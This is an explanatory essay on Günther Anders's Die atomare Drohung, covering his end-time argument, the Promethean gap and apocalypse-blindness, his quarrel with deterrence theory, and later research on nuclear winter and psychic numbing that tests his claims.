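# Günther Anders's Die atomare Drohung: the end-time and blindness to apocalypse

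## What is Die atomare Drohung, and what was it written against?

*Die atomare Drohung* ("The Atomic Threat") is a collection of writings on nuclear weapons by the German-born philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992). The Munich publisher C.H. Beck first published it in 1972 as *Endzeit und Zeitenende* ("End-time and End of Time") and gave it its present title in 1981. Two ideas connect its eleven chapters. Anders argues that since the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, humanity has lived in an "end-time" (*Endzeit*), an age in which it can destroy itself any day and which only that destruction could end. He also argues that people fail to grasp the danger because of a "Promethean gap" (*prometheisches Gefälle*) between what they can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for.

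### Anders and the bomb

Anders grew up as Günther Stern in a secular German-Jewish milieu in Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland. He took his doctorate in 1923 under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and also studied with Martin Heidegger. According to the historian Harold Marcuse's *Günther Anders on the Web* (2002), a Berlin editor with too many Sterns on his staff suggested that he call himself something different, so he took the German word for "different", *anders*, as his pen name. He fled to Paris in 1933 and moved to the United States in 1936, where he lived largely from odd jobs, including factory work and a stint in a Hollywood costume warehouse. He settled in Vienna in 1950.

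Anders heard of the bombing of Hiroshima on the radio. He later recalled that his thinking and imagination went on strike for years. In a 1982 introduction, partly reproduced on the website Aphelis, he dates his first halfway successful attempt to write about the event to 1952 or 1953. Even then he wrote little more than a confession that he could not picture what "we" had made. A few days later, he says, he realized that this inability was itself the danger, because it made a repetition of Hiroshima likely.

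So the theory of the Promethean gap began partly as Anders's description of himself, but he had the idea before Hiroshima became its largest case. *The Second Death* (Pollmann, 2024) quotes a 1944 diary entry about the Nazi murders in which Anders already complains that human perception is too short-sighted for the havoc people can wreak.

From the mid-1950s Anders was an activist as well as a writer. Marcuse credits him and the writer Robert Jungk with founding the anti-nuclear movement in 1954. Mass protest in West Germany came a little later, when Konrad Adenauer's government planned to arm the new army, the Bundeswehr, with nuclear weapons under American control. According to Pollmann, one and a half million citizens protested over several months under the slogan *Kampf dem Atomtod* ("Fight Atomic Death"). The Social Democrats, who had led the campaign, dropped it in 1959 and accepted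 NATO's doctrine of deterrence. A movement outside parliament carried on, and in West Berlin Anders became something like its icon. He found the role a little absurd. In April 1958 he wrote to his former wife, Hannah Arendt, that as a "so-called nuclear moral expert" he constantly had to supply exclamation points and nothing else.

That same year he travelled to Japan for an international congress against atomic and hydrogen bombs, and visited Hiroshima. Enzo Traverso recounts in *Auschwitz and Hiroshima*, published in Historical Materialism, that Anders spoke in the market square in Kyoto to an audience that included Buddhist monks, and told them that Hiroshima concerned everyone because it could now happen to the whole planet. In his published diary of the journey, Anders records a friend's complaint that he had shut himself up in one "nuclear idée fixe" and was missing out on the rest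 of life. He partly agreed, replying that the bare question of whether the world would go on had no depth.

### The opponents

The protests targeted Adenauer's rearmament plans, but Anders had a broader target. In "Theses for the Atomic Age", 22 short theses from 1959 that became chapter VI of the book, he says the enemy is the atomic situation as such. Because it threatens everybody, he argues, people who have until now regarded each other as enemies must become allies against it.

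His main intellectual opponent was the case for deterrence as a defence of freedom. He attributes it both to the philosopher Karl Jaspers and to the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss: without the threat of total annihilation, the West could not hold totalitarianism in check. The fifth thesis, which readers of Spanish can find in *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019), offers four replies:

- The bomb has already been used, by a state that was in no danger of falling to a totalitarian power.
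- The argument dates from the years when only one side had the bomb, and has since become suicidal.
- Political conditions change and will go on changing, while a nuclear war would rule out any further change.
- To threaten annihilation is itself totalitarian, because it is blackmail and turns the earth into a concentration camp without an exit.

The first argument shows that possession can lead to use, but a defender of deterrence can grant this and still claim that the threat restrains a rival. The third is stronger because people can outlive a dictatorship but not extinction. But it is decisive only for someone who refuses to weigh probabilities, since a small risk of war might still seem worth taking to avoid a large risk of tyranny. Anders does not weigh these risks against each other in the thesis.

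Anders had opponents on his own side too. Dries and Walker (2023), in *Endzeitstimmungsbild*, the fullest recent account of the book, read his work as a response to left-wing theorists who asked who owned the machines but seldom what the machines did to people. He knew that such criticism met with hostility. In 1956 he described a conference at which he had spoken about the flood of pictures in modern life, without proposing any remedy, and an audience member had called him a "romantic reactionary". The man explained that anyone who criticises such things obstructs industry and sales, and therefore progress. Anders retorted that everyone was already arguing about machine-breaking without admitting it, because a debate about abolishing the atomic bomb is a debate about destroying a device.

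### The Commandments and the Theses

Anders's "Commandments in the Atomic Age" appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in July 1957. In them, he tells readers to think first of the atom when they wake, and then that the possibility of the apocalypse is "our work" and that we do not know what we are doing. In 1959 his wife, the American pianist Charlotte Zelka, translated them so that he could send them to Claude Eatherly, a pilot from the Hiroshima squadron with whom he had begun to correspond. The commandments were printed with that correspondence, which became a bestseller, and are not a chapter of *Die atomare Drohung*.

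The Theses grew out of a two-day seminar on the moral problems of the atomic age that Anders held at the Free University of Berlin in February 1959. At the end, the students asked him for a paper they could discuss, and he left them the Theses, on the understanding that the text was for debate only. He said he had written the Theses down so that they would not come true. A Berlin journal printed them in 1960, and the *Massachusetts Review* published Zelka's English version in 1962. Pollmann finds them simpler than Anders's earlier work, an "aesthetic-political manifesto" rather than a complex moral theory, which is fair given their purpose.

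### The eleven chapters

The book gathers pieces that Anders wrote for different occasions, mostly between the late 1950s and the end of the 1960s. Dries and Walker count ten essays, manifestos and lectures, plus one fable. In the order of the 2003 edition of *Die atomare Drohung* they are:

- **I. "Die beweinte Zukunft"** (The Mourned Future): the fable, written in 1961, which retells the story of Noah.
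- **II. "Der Sprung"** (The Leap): an essay that touches on the "totalitarianism" of modern technology.
- **III. "Über Verantwortung heute"** (On Responsibility Today): a lecture, given first in English in Kyoto and then in Berlin in 1959, on how the division of labour undermines conscience.
- **IV. "Atomarer Mord – kein Selbstmord"** (Atomic Murder, Not Suicide): an attack on the phrase "suicide of humanity", which hides the fact that particular people would be killing others.
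- **V. "Unmoral im Atomzeitalter"** (Immorality in the Atomic Age): a warning, according to its subtitle, issued during a lull.
- **VI. "Thesen zum Atomzeitalter"**: the Theses.
- **VII. "Die Wurzeln der Apokalypse-Blindheit"** (The Roots of Apocalypse-Blindness): an account of why people hardly feel their "atomic misery" as misery.
- **VIII. "Verharmlosung. Ihre Methoden"** (Playing Down: Its Methods): on ways of making the danger sound harmless.
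- **IX. "Der hippokratische Eid"** (The Hippocratic Oath): on a "product strike", the refusal to do work that serves mass destruction.
- **X. "Das monströseste Datum"** (The Most Monstrous Date): on August 1945.
- **XI. "Die Frist"** (The Reprieve): the full statement of the end-time argument.

Chapters VI, VII and XI contain the main argument. Chapter VI, the Theses, summarises it, chapter VII explains the blindness to apocalypse, and chapter XI explains the end-time. Chapters III and IX draw the practical consequences. Anders repeats himself and changes his mind in the book rather than presenting a system. Dries and Walker see this as a strength. Anders had a reputation for tiresome moralising, but they think he is hardly anywhere else so thoughtful and self-critical. In chapter IX, for instance, he calls his reflections "pure aporetics", meaning that they lay out a difficulty without offering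 to solve it.

### Editions and first readers

The book came out in 1972, too late for the movement for which Anders had written most of these pieces, which had by then, as he put it, withered away. C.H. Beck printed 3,300 copies. The Vietnam War had drawn attention away from the bomb, and fear of environmental pollution was growing; the Club of Rome's report *The Limits to Growth* appeared the same year. Anders had also risked the goodwill of the student left in 1968 by reversing Marx's famous line about philosophers who only interpret the world. He declared that interpreting the changes already under way was at least as urgent as making new ones.

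The reviewers were nonetheless distinguished. Hermann Mörchen, a pupil of Heidegger, reviewed the book in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in March 1972 under the headline "Kassandra". In *Die Zeit* that July, the essayist Jean Améry called Anders the most lucid critic of the technical world because he avoided both the naivety of mere fear of technology and the naivety of believing that everything comes down to economics.

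The book became successful with its second edition, which C.H. Beck published in 1981 with a new preface and the punchier title but otherwise unchanged. Two years earlier, in its "double-track" decision, NATO had agreed to station new American medium-range missiles in Western Europe while offering Moscow talks about limiting them, and a mass peace movement had formed in response. One reviewer reported that thousands of people read Anders's theses at the Protestant church congress in Hamburg in 1981 and discussed them in working groups. A third edition followed the same year, and the book was in its fifth by 1986. Dries and Walker trace its influence as far as the Saarbrücken state chancellery of the Social Democrat Oskar Lafontaine, but leave the actual extent of that influence to future research.

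The book sold modestly. The publisher can no longer give exact figures, but sales had reached a good 13,000 copies by the end of the 1980s and somewhat more than 17,000 to date, so most of its readers found it within a single decade, when missiles were in the news. Later editions appeared in 1993, 2003 (2,750 copies) and February 2023. The book has been translated into French (2006/07) and Japanese (2016). A Norwegian translation was planned for 2025 but does not seem to have come out as of December 2026, nor does a complete English one. English readers have the Theses and a few other pieces, such as *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (2019), a translation of pages from the end of the book.

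### The 1956 volume and the method of exaggeration

Anders laid the groundwork in an earlier book of four essays, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human", 1956). The first essay is about the shame people feel before their own perfect machines, the second about radio and television, and the third about Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*. In the fourth, "On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Apocalypse Blindness", Anders coined the term "apocalypse-blindness" for people's inability to grasp a catastrophe they have themselves made possible. Chapter VII of *Die atomare Drohung* has nearly the same title but is a different text. English readers had only extracts from the 1956 volume until the University of Minnesota Press published the first full translation, by Christopher John Müller, as *The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025). Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human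 Obsolescence*, praises the translation but warns socialists against accepting the book uncritically, because Anders tends to treat technology apart from the capitalism that produces it.

The introduction to that volume also explains how Anders wanted to be read. He called his method "occasional philosophy" (*Gelegenheitsphilosophie*), a cross between metaphysics and journalism that starts from something disturbing in the present and moves without notice to questions of principle and back. He was not troubled by whether the result still counted as philosophy, remarking that nobody cares whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable so long as it is nourishing.

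His second warning is about how literally to take him. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, Anders (1956) wrote that parts of the book will look like exaggerations because they are. Some things are invisible to the naked eye, and we can know them only by exaggerating them, as a microscope enlarges things to show the truth. He thought this was true of human feelings and habits. They were still catching up with technology and had mostly got only part of the way, so he followed the change to its end point and portrayed people as if they had already reached it.

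One of his examples shows both the strength and the risk of the procedure. Anders had read in the American press about a bomber pilot who tried after the war to take in what he had done, could not, and withdrew to a monastery. After a year there, the pilot said, "I still don't get it". Anders calls him a spokesman for present-day humanity. The example is striking, but it is a single newspaper story. Anders also never says how much he has enlarged, whereas a microscope has a known magnification and other people can check what it shows.

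Anders claims the right to exaggerate when he portrays people's state of mind, but he insists that he describes the danger literally. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom* he answers critics who accused him of playing with religious language by saying that the word "apocalypse" has had a literal sense only since 1945, and that all earlier uses were metaphors. His claims about what the bomb can do should therefore be judged as statements of fact, but those about what people can no longer feel or imagine deliberately overstate a tendency and need evidence from outside his own writing. As Dawsey (2004) notes in *History after Hiroshima*, Anders asked in 1982 to be taken as an advocate of "militant theses" that "at least deserve to be attacked", and complained that nobody had yet attacked his earlier books.

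## Why does Anders think the atomic age can end only with humanity?

Anders argues that human beings have gained the power to kill all of humanity and can never lose it. If both claims are true, no later period of history will be free of the danger.

### From mortal people to a mortal humanity

In the 1956 essay, Anders explains the first premise by rewriting the textbook logic sentence "All men are mortal". According to Pollmann, he says this sentence would have drawn jeers if posted above the gates of the Nazi extermination camps, where the truth was "All men are exterminable". The bomb changed the subject of the sentence from all men to humankind as a whole, which can now be exterminated. Unlike even the worst massacres, a war that killed all of humanity would leave nobody to bury the dead or remember them.

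The American magazine Dissent printed part of the essay in English as *Reflections on the H Bomb*. In it, Anders compares humanity's new power with God's. Creating something from nothing was once the mark of omnipotence, and people can now do the reverse and reduce everything to nothing. In the Theses, Anders adds that the same power leaves everyone helpless, since others can wipe us out at any moment.

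Anders drew some hope from this shared exposure. In a 1956 passage quoted in the German monthly Blätter, he says the bomb made people into one humanity, as those about to die, which religions, philosophies, empires and revolutions had not managed to do. He was more careful in *Die atomare Drohung*. Dries and Walker point out that he calls the singular "humanity" misleading there, for the same reason that he rejects the phrase "suicide of humanity".

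### Why disarmament would not end the end-time

The second premise comes from *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, where Anders imagines the anti-nuclear movement winning one victory after another. First, governments stop testing. He says this may mean little, because they may already have tested all the designs they need and have enough bombs, and it would be uneconomical to make mankind "deader than dead". Next they stop production, and finally they destroy every bomb. People would still "have" the bomb in the sense that matters, because they would know how to make it. In an age of mass production, a single object matters less than its type, and anyone with the design can make another copy. No one can get rid of the designs either, because "the blueprints are indestructible like Plato's ideas", the eternal forms that Plato thought physical things were copies of.

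Anders therefore concludes that the goal has to be never to use the bomb, rather than never to have it, even though people will always be able to use it. He does not call disarmament useless, but he does call it "utterly insufficient", because no single act can remove the danger and people have to keep it at bay by "daily repeated acts". Some of his opponents agreed that human knowledge makes the danger permanent. *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024) quotes Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of nuclear deterrence, who wrote that man's capability for self-destruction is ineradicable because "he knows too much".

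Anders therefore thinks this is the last age even if it lasts forever. He claims that the danger is permanent, not that the end is certain. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, he says we cannot know whether the end of time has arrived, only that we live permanently in the end-time. People may put off the end again and again, and so "make the end times endless". In the second thesis he therefore describes himself and his allies as both apocalypticists, because they believe the end is possible, and enemies of the apocalypse, because they fight it. He also says there that the basic moral question has changed from how we should live to whether we will live.

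### The reprieve and the naked apocalypse

*Frist*, the German word translated here as "reprieve", means a deadline or the time allowed before one. Anders uses it for a span of time defined by its end. He compares it to a ride on a sleigh racing towards an abyss. The passengers are already in a catastrophe, although they have not yet gone over the edge.

His model for such a time is the situation of the first Christians, who expected Christ to return soon and bring in the kingdom of God. Anders finds four likenesses. The early Christians had to persuade their contemporaries that they were living in a reprieve and not in just any period. They met with disbelief and mockery. They regarded the world as merely "still there". And they had to explain why the delay did not refute them, as people who warn of nuclear war have to explain that "not yet" does not mean "never". The differences matter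 more to him:

| | Early Christians | People in the atomic age |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for expecting the end | A prophecy that did not come true | Weapons that exist |
| The human part in it | Human guilt brings on God's judgement | People manufacture the end themselves |
| What comes afterwards | The kingdom of God | Nothing |
| The message | Good news: the future has begun | Terrifying news: the lack of a future has begun |
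| Effect on history | Gives it a direction | Threatens to cancel it, including the past |
| The task | To keep faith while the end delays | To stop the end from coming |

The third row is the naked apocalypse, a downfall with nothing better after it. Anders thought that hardly anyone before 1945 had conceived of it, apart from natural philosophers who speculated about the heat death of the universe. Believers in progress expected the kingdom without any apocalypse. Communists kept both, with the revolution as the apocalypse and the classless society as the kingdom. Even the nihilists of the nineteenth century, who wanted to destroy God and moral values, never doubted that the world would survive, which is why Anders calls them "good old nihilists".

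A critic could turn Anders's comparison against him, arguing that if two thousand years of delay discredit the Christian expectation, decades without a nuclear war should begin to discredit his. Anders would reply that his expectation rests on a device and the Christian one on a prophecy. Jesus told his disciples that the Son of Man would come before they had gone through the cities of Israel, and that did not happen. Anders sets no date and says only that the destruction is possible. Survival therefore can neither confirm nor disprove his claim, and only its two premises can be tested.

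### The second death of the past

Anders thinks that extinction would also erase the dead, because nobody would be left to remember them. In the 1956 essay, he asks how something that existed would differ from something that never did if nobody could remember it. In the seventh thesis, he includes our ancestors in an "International of the generations", because if we die, they die a second time, and it will be as though they had never existed. In the Commandments, he pictures human history as an episode between two nothingnesses, with nobody left to tell one from the other. In the fable that opens the book, Noah goes out into the street dressed in mourning for tomorrow's dead, since nobody will be there to mourn them after the flood.

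The phrase "the second death" comes from the Book of Revelation, where it means damnation. Schell (1982) also used it as the title of the middle part of *The Fate of the Earth*, his bestseller about nuclear war.

Taken literally, the idea is hard to defend. If everyone who knows about the Roman Empire died tomorrow, it would still be true that the Roman Empire existed. Anders usually qualifies the claim with "as though", but in *Apocalypse without Kingdom* he goes further and says that the mere possibility of the end has already "de-ontologized" the past, or taken away its being. A more modest version survives the objection. People in the past wrote books, planted forests and started arguments expecting others to come after them, and extinction would leave no one to inherit any of it.

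### Jaspers and the case for deterrence

Karl Jaspers gave a radio lecture on the atomic bomb in 1956 and expanded it into a long book two years later. He accepted most of what Anders says about the danger. According to *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility* (Andrén, 2019), Jaspers considered the self-annihilation of humanity likely, and held that even if people avoid it they will have to live with the threat, because the knowledge of how to make the bombs now exists. On Bousquet's account, he thought that fear could deter the final war only for a time, and that miscalculation or desperation would eventually bring it about unless people abolished war altogether. To do that, they would first have to change inwardly, one by one.

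Jaspers and Anders disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Jaspers saw two ultimate dangers: the bomb, which could take away life, and totalitarian rule, which could take away a life worth living. He also considered the readiness to sacrifice one's life the foundation of true humanity. On this view, the West may accept some risk of extinction to stay free. Anders responds to this argument in the fifth thesis.

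In the Commandments, Anders rejects the claim by defenders of deterrence that governments build the bomb only in order not to use it. He replies that no such object has ever existed. At best, some objects sometimes went unused because the threat was enough. He also denies that the bomb can be a means to anything, because a means disappears into its end, whereas the bomb's effect would destroy every end together with the world.

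The second argument works well against fighting a nuclear war for the sake of freedom. It works less well against threatening one, because a successful threat destroys nothing. The dispute therefore depends on how long the threat can keep succeeding. The end-time argument helps Anders here, because if the danger is permanent, deterrence has to work forever without a single failure.

Anders disliked Jaspers's book for other reasons too. Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, quotes letters in which Anders tells Arendt that his own arguments are "starkly anti-Jasperian" and complains that Jaspers's lecture lacks urgency. Grelz thinks Anders never fully explained his hostility and traces it to his dislike of existentialism. But besides the disagreement over deterrence, Anders gives a more specific reason in the seventeenth of his Theses, where he rejects what he takes to be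 Jaspers's assumption that people in power can imagine the danger better than ordinary people.

### Has humanity already passed the test?

Anders also rejects the other reply of the day, that the worst was over. People who held this view argued that the early years were more dangerous because one country had a monopoly on the bomb and nobody had experience with it. By the 1960s both sides could destroy each other and had learned to live with that, so "the exam is already behind us". Anders compares this to Christian theologians treating the delay of the kingdom as a sign that it was coming. He thinks people now made the reverse mistake by treating the delay of the catastrophe as a sign that it was not coming. He answers that only the invention that makes the catastrophe possible is behind us.

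To test this answer, suppose that every year brings the same 1% chance of extinction, a figure chosen for illustration and not as an estimate of the real risk. The chance of surviving *n* years is then 0.99 to the power of *n*, or about 37% for 100 years and less than 1% for 500. Humanity would have had a 44% chance of getting from 1945 to 2026, so its survival is little evidence against a risk of 1% a year. It is stronger evidence against a risk of 5% a year, at which the chance of lasting these 81 years would have been under 2%. So Anders is right that survival does not prove safety, but it does make the higher levels of risk less likely. Some philosophers would discount this evidence further, because nobody would be around to observe the opposite result.

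Suppose instead that the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years. The yearly risks add up to 0.5 over the first 50 years, 0.25 over the next 50, and 1 over all time. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then about e⁻¹, or 37% again. Humanity has some chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total, which they can do without ever reaching zero.

The second case resembles what the philosopher Toby Ord hopes for. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that humanity entered a uniquely dangerous period with the first atomic test in July 1945, three weeks before Anders's date. He thinks this period can last only a few centuries, because humanity will either destroy itself or reach "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or of permanently losing our future prospects is low and stays low. In the illustration, people who got through the first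 200 years of falling risk would have a 94% chance of surviving for good, whereas under a constant risk they would be no safer than their ancestors.

Anders would still say that those fortunate descendants live in the end-time, because they could destroy themselves on any day. In his sense of the word, he would be right. But his argument shows only that the risk can never be zero, not that it cannot keep shrinking. It is unclear whether the risk is shrinking. In 2026 the world has roughly 12,200 nuclear weapons, far fewer than at the height of the Cold War, but every nuclear state is modernising its arsenal, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February.

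### Can people forget how to build the bomb?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) disputes the view, suggested by Anders's comparison with Plato's ideas, that building a bomb is only a matter of following a design. They interviewed American weapons designers and found that much of the work depended on judgement that people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. Soviet and British scientists knew a good deal about the American design and still needed years to build their own bombs. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if no one did this work for a generation, much of the skill would disappear and later builders would have to reinvent it.

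Something similar has happened on a small scale. When American engineers tried to refurbish an ageing warhead in the 2000s, they found they no longer knew how to make one of its materials, code-named Fogbank. Their predecessors had kept few records, and almost everyone with the relevant experience had left. But the engineers eventually worked out how to make it again, which also supports Anders. People who know that a bomb is possible, and who have modern physics and computers, would probably manage to rebuild one.

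The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form, that people could rebuild the bomb but would need time. That delay matters more than Anders allows. In a disarmed world that had lost the skill to build the bomb, destruction would be months or years away rather than possible at any moment, and other countries might notice the preparations and stop them. Such a world would not be safe forever, but it would differ enough from ours to deserve another name.

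### Would a nuclear war kill everyone?

The first premise is harder to defend. Anders dates the end-time from 6 August 1945, when nobody could have wiped out humanity. Bousquet points out that extinction became conceivable in practice only with thermonuclear bombs, about a thousand times more powerful than the first atomic bombs, and with the arsenals of the mid-1960s. Anders's date is therefore about twenty years too early to mark when people could destroy humanity, although from then on they could see where the technology was heading.

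Later research gave the premise better support than Anders had. In 1983 scientists introduced the term "nuclear winter" for the cold and darkness that would follow if smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill some 360 million people directly and more than five billion through starvation. In their models, though, Australia and New Zealand could feed themselves much better than most countries. Other researchers doubt that so much soot would rise so high. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018) and found little lasting effect on the climate.

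Complete extinction looks very unlikely in most recent models, though the uncertainty is large and a social collapse could expose survivors to other dangers. In a poll at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the experts' median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction within the century was 1%. That is roughly a hundredth of the risk in the illustration. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about another 6,900 years.

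It would matter a great deal to Anders's argument if a few million people survived a nuclear war. Survivors would remember the dead, so there would be no second death. They might also lack the industry to build another bomb for centuries, in which case the end-time would be over but humanity would not. Anders overlooks this possibility because he considers only two outcomes, the world as it is or nothing at all.

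### Worlds that have already ended

Some critics object more to where Anders's premises direct people's attention than to the premises themselves. Dries and Walker remark that anyone as fixed on nuclear catastrophe as Anders was could easily miss the countless apocalypses that had already happened or were under way. They cite *The Ends of the World* (2017), in which the Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro argue that for the indigenous peoples of the Americas the world ended with the European conquest. Epidemics, massacres and slavery killed the great majority of them. Their descendants have lived in the aftermath for five centuries and have practical knowledge of it that people who fear a first apocalypse lack.

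Anders partly saw the problem. Dries and Walker note that he recognised how much of a luxury thinking about the end of the world must seem to people in the global South. He could also answer that a conquered people had neighbours and descendants who could remember it, whereas extinction leaves no one. But this is a difference of degree. Even without nuclear war, ancestors already suffer something very like a second death when the last speakers of their language die and their stories die with them.

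The French philosopher Michaël Fœssel makes a different complaint in *Après la fin du monde* (2012). He distinguishes the survival of life from the existence of a world, meaning a setting that people share and can change. He argues that those who put preventing catastrophe above everything else end up defending life as such and stop asking what kind of world they want. Anders's second thesis is open to this criticism because it replaces the question of how to live with the question of whether we will. The essayist Guillaume Paoli, whom Dries and Walker quote, makes a related point about climate change when he says that people must decide what to do with the reprieve as well as prolong it. Anders could reply that people can decide this only while they are alive. But because the end-time may last forever, they cannot wait for the danger to pass before deciding.

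## Why, according to Anders, do people not see the danger, and does the evidence support him?

Anders thought people had enough information about the danger. In the 1956 essay he quotes Einstein's warning that the spectre of general annihilation was becoming ever clearer. Anders says everyone could read this in the newspaper, but people did not react, just as they do not react to other newspaper reports. He claimed that the bomb caused less fear than the threat of a flu epidemic would. He considered the Promethean gap the main cause of this apocalypse-blindness.

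### Making, imagining and feeling

Anders treats making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility as separate faculties, each with its own capacity. In the Commandments, he roughly estimates that people can at best repent the murder of one person and perhaps imagine ten, but can destroy a hundred thousand without difficulty. According to the 1956 essay, making and thinking can expand at will, imagination expands much less, and feeling seems almost rigid by comparison. More powerful weapons therefore widen the gap between what people can do and what they can imagine or feel.

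He named it after Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire for humans in Greek myth. In the ninth thesis, Anders calls people in the atomic age "inverted utopians" because they cannot imagine what they make, whereas ordinary utopians cannot make what they imagine.

Anders did not consider the gap between the faculties a defect in itself. They have different tasks, so it would probably be a biological disadvantage if they all had the same reach. The gap becomes a problem when it grows so wide that the faculties no longer deal with the same object. His example is a bomber pilot who was asked by an interviewer what he had been thinking about during his flight, and replied that he could not stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator.

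Anders expected readers to object that this was only the old difference between abstract thought and perception. He replied that destroying a city is not an act of abstraction, and that imagining the destruction, which people fail to do, is not perception. He also distinguished knowing from grasping. He argued that people know what a nuclear war would do, but that this knowledge is closer to ignorance than to understanding. He thought this was as true of a president as of a miner, so nobody is competent to decide about the apocalypse.

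In the eleventh thesis, Anders introduces the term "supraliminal". Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal if it is too small to produce a reaction. Anders says they have overlooked the opposite case, a stimulus too large to produce a reaction or trigger any inhibition. The analogy is weak, because an extremely loud noise hurts rather than going unnoticed. It also combines two claims, that feeling stops growing as the number of victims rises and that it disappears. His comparison of one, ten and a hundred thousand victims supports only the first claim.

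### Do people feel less for larger numbers?

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and described in *Death in Life* (1968) how many of them had stopped feeling anything among so many dead. He called this "psychic numbing". The psychologist Paul Slovic later used the term for the weak response of onlookers to large numbers of victims, which is milder and more common.

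In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found that people placed a higher value on a programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In another experiment, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. People were responding partly to the proportion of lives saved.

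William Desvousges and colleagues found an even flatter response in a survey about birds in the early 1990s. They asked separate groups how much their households would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of waste-oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Respondents may have pictured a single bird soaked in oil and based their answers on how it made them feel. But the questionnaire also described even the largest number as only about 2% of the bird population, which may have made all three seem small. Exxon paid for the research while it was facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Most later surveys of this kind found at least some response to scale.

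Other experiments suggest that feeling can fall as well as level off. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues used self-reports and physiological measurements to study people's feelings towards children in need. They found that compassion and donations could begin to decline with the second child. The decline reversed when they described several children as a unit. This last result is a problem for Anders, because a fixed capacity for feeling should not depend on how someone groups the victims.

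These findings support different versions of Anders's claim. Suppose that feeling rises by one unit whenever the number of deaths multiplies by ten. One death then produces one unit, ten produce two, and a hundred thousand produce six. Feeling falls far behind the number of deaths but never stops growing. On Anders's scale it would stay at one however many people died, and would drop to zero if the event were supraliminal. The experiments with refugees support the pattern of slowing growth. *Compassion Fade* found a decline, but only as the number of children rose to a handful, so it is weak evidence about responses to a hundred thousand deaths.

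A survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), comes closer to Anders's subject. Americans read about an imaginary war in which the United States could either invade Iran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56% preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% still preferred it if it would kill two million, twenty times as many. Numbness may explain why support fell so little. Another possible reason is that many respondents gave little weight to the lives of enemy civilians, which is a moral judgement rather than a failure of imagination.

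### How do people judge extinction?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States think about the end of humanity. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dead or that between 80% and everyone dead. Anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because it also cancels the whole future, should choose the second difference.

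In one of the main experiments, only 23% did. The figure rose to 44% when the question was about zebras, to about half when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they described a very good future that extinction would prevent. Most people evidently focused on the immediate deaths and did not think of the missing future until someone mentioned it. This fits Anders's remark in the eighth thesis that people can picture the absence of one thing within the world but not the absence of the world. But a short text changed many answers, so the participants could consider the loss when prompted.

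Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found something close to Anders's difference between knowing and grasping in *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023). The median American estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5%, but participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. They may not have grasped what 5% means, or they may have weighed it against problems they considered more certain.

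### A limit or a refusal?

Some of the best-known evidence has not held up. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and the chance to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. When Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the study with about a thousand Americans in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), they found no such difference. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results. An earlier meta-analysis had put the average effect at a correlation of only 0.05. So it is doubtful that one named victim reliably moves people more than a statistic does. The separate finding that people respond weakly to increases in number is largely unaffected.

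Even a perfect replication would have shown little about the limits of feeling. These studies can show how people usually respond, but Anders's claim is about what they are able to feel. The studies mostly measure donations or ratings by people who spend a few minutes reading about strangers, and a donation depends on income and on whether the money will help, as well as on compassion. No experiment can make someone responsible for a hundred thousand deaths and measure the remorse.

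In *Escaping Affect* (2011), Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne tried to find out whether people are unable or unwilling to feel compassion for many victims. They showed participants either one or eight children suffering in Darfur. Only participants who expected to be asked for a donation felt less compassion for the eight. In a further experiment, people felt less for the group when the researchers told them to dampen their feelings, but not when told to let their feelings come. Cameron and Payne concluded that people hold back feelings that threaten to overwhelm them or cost them something. If so, people are able to feel for many victims but avoid doing so.

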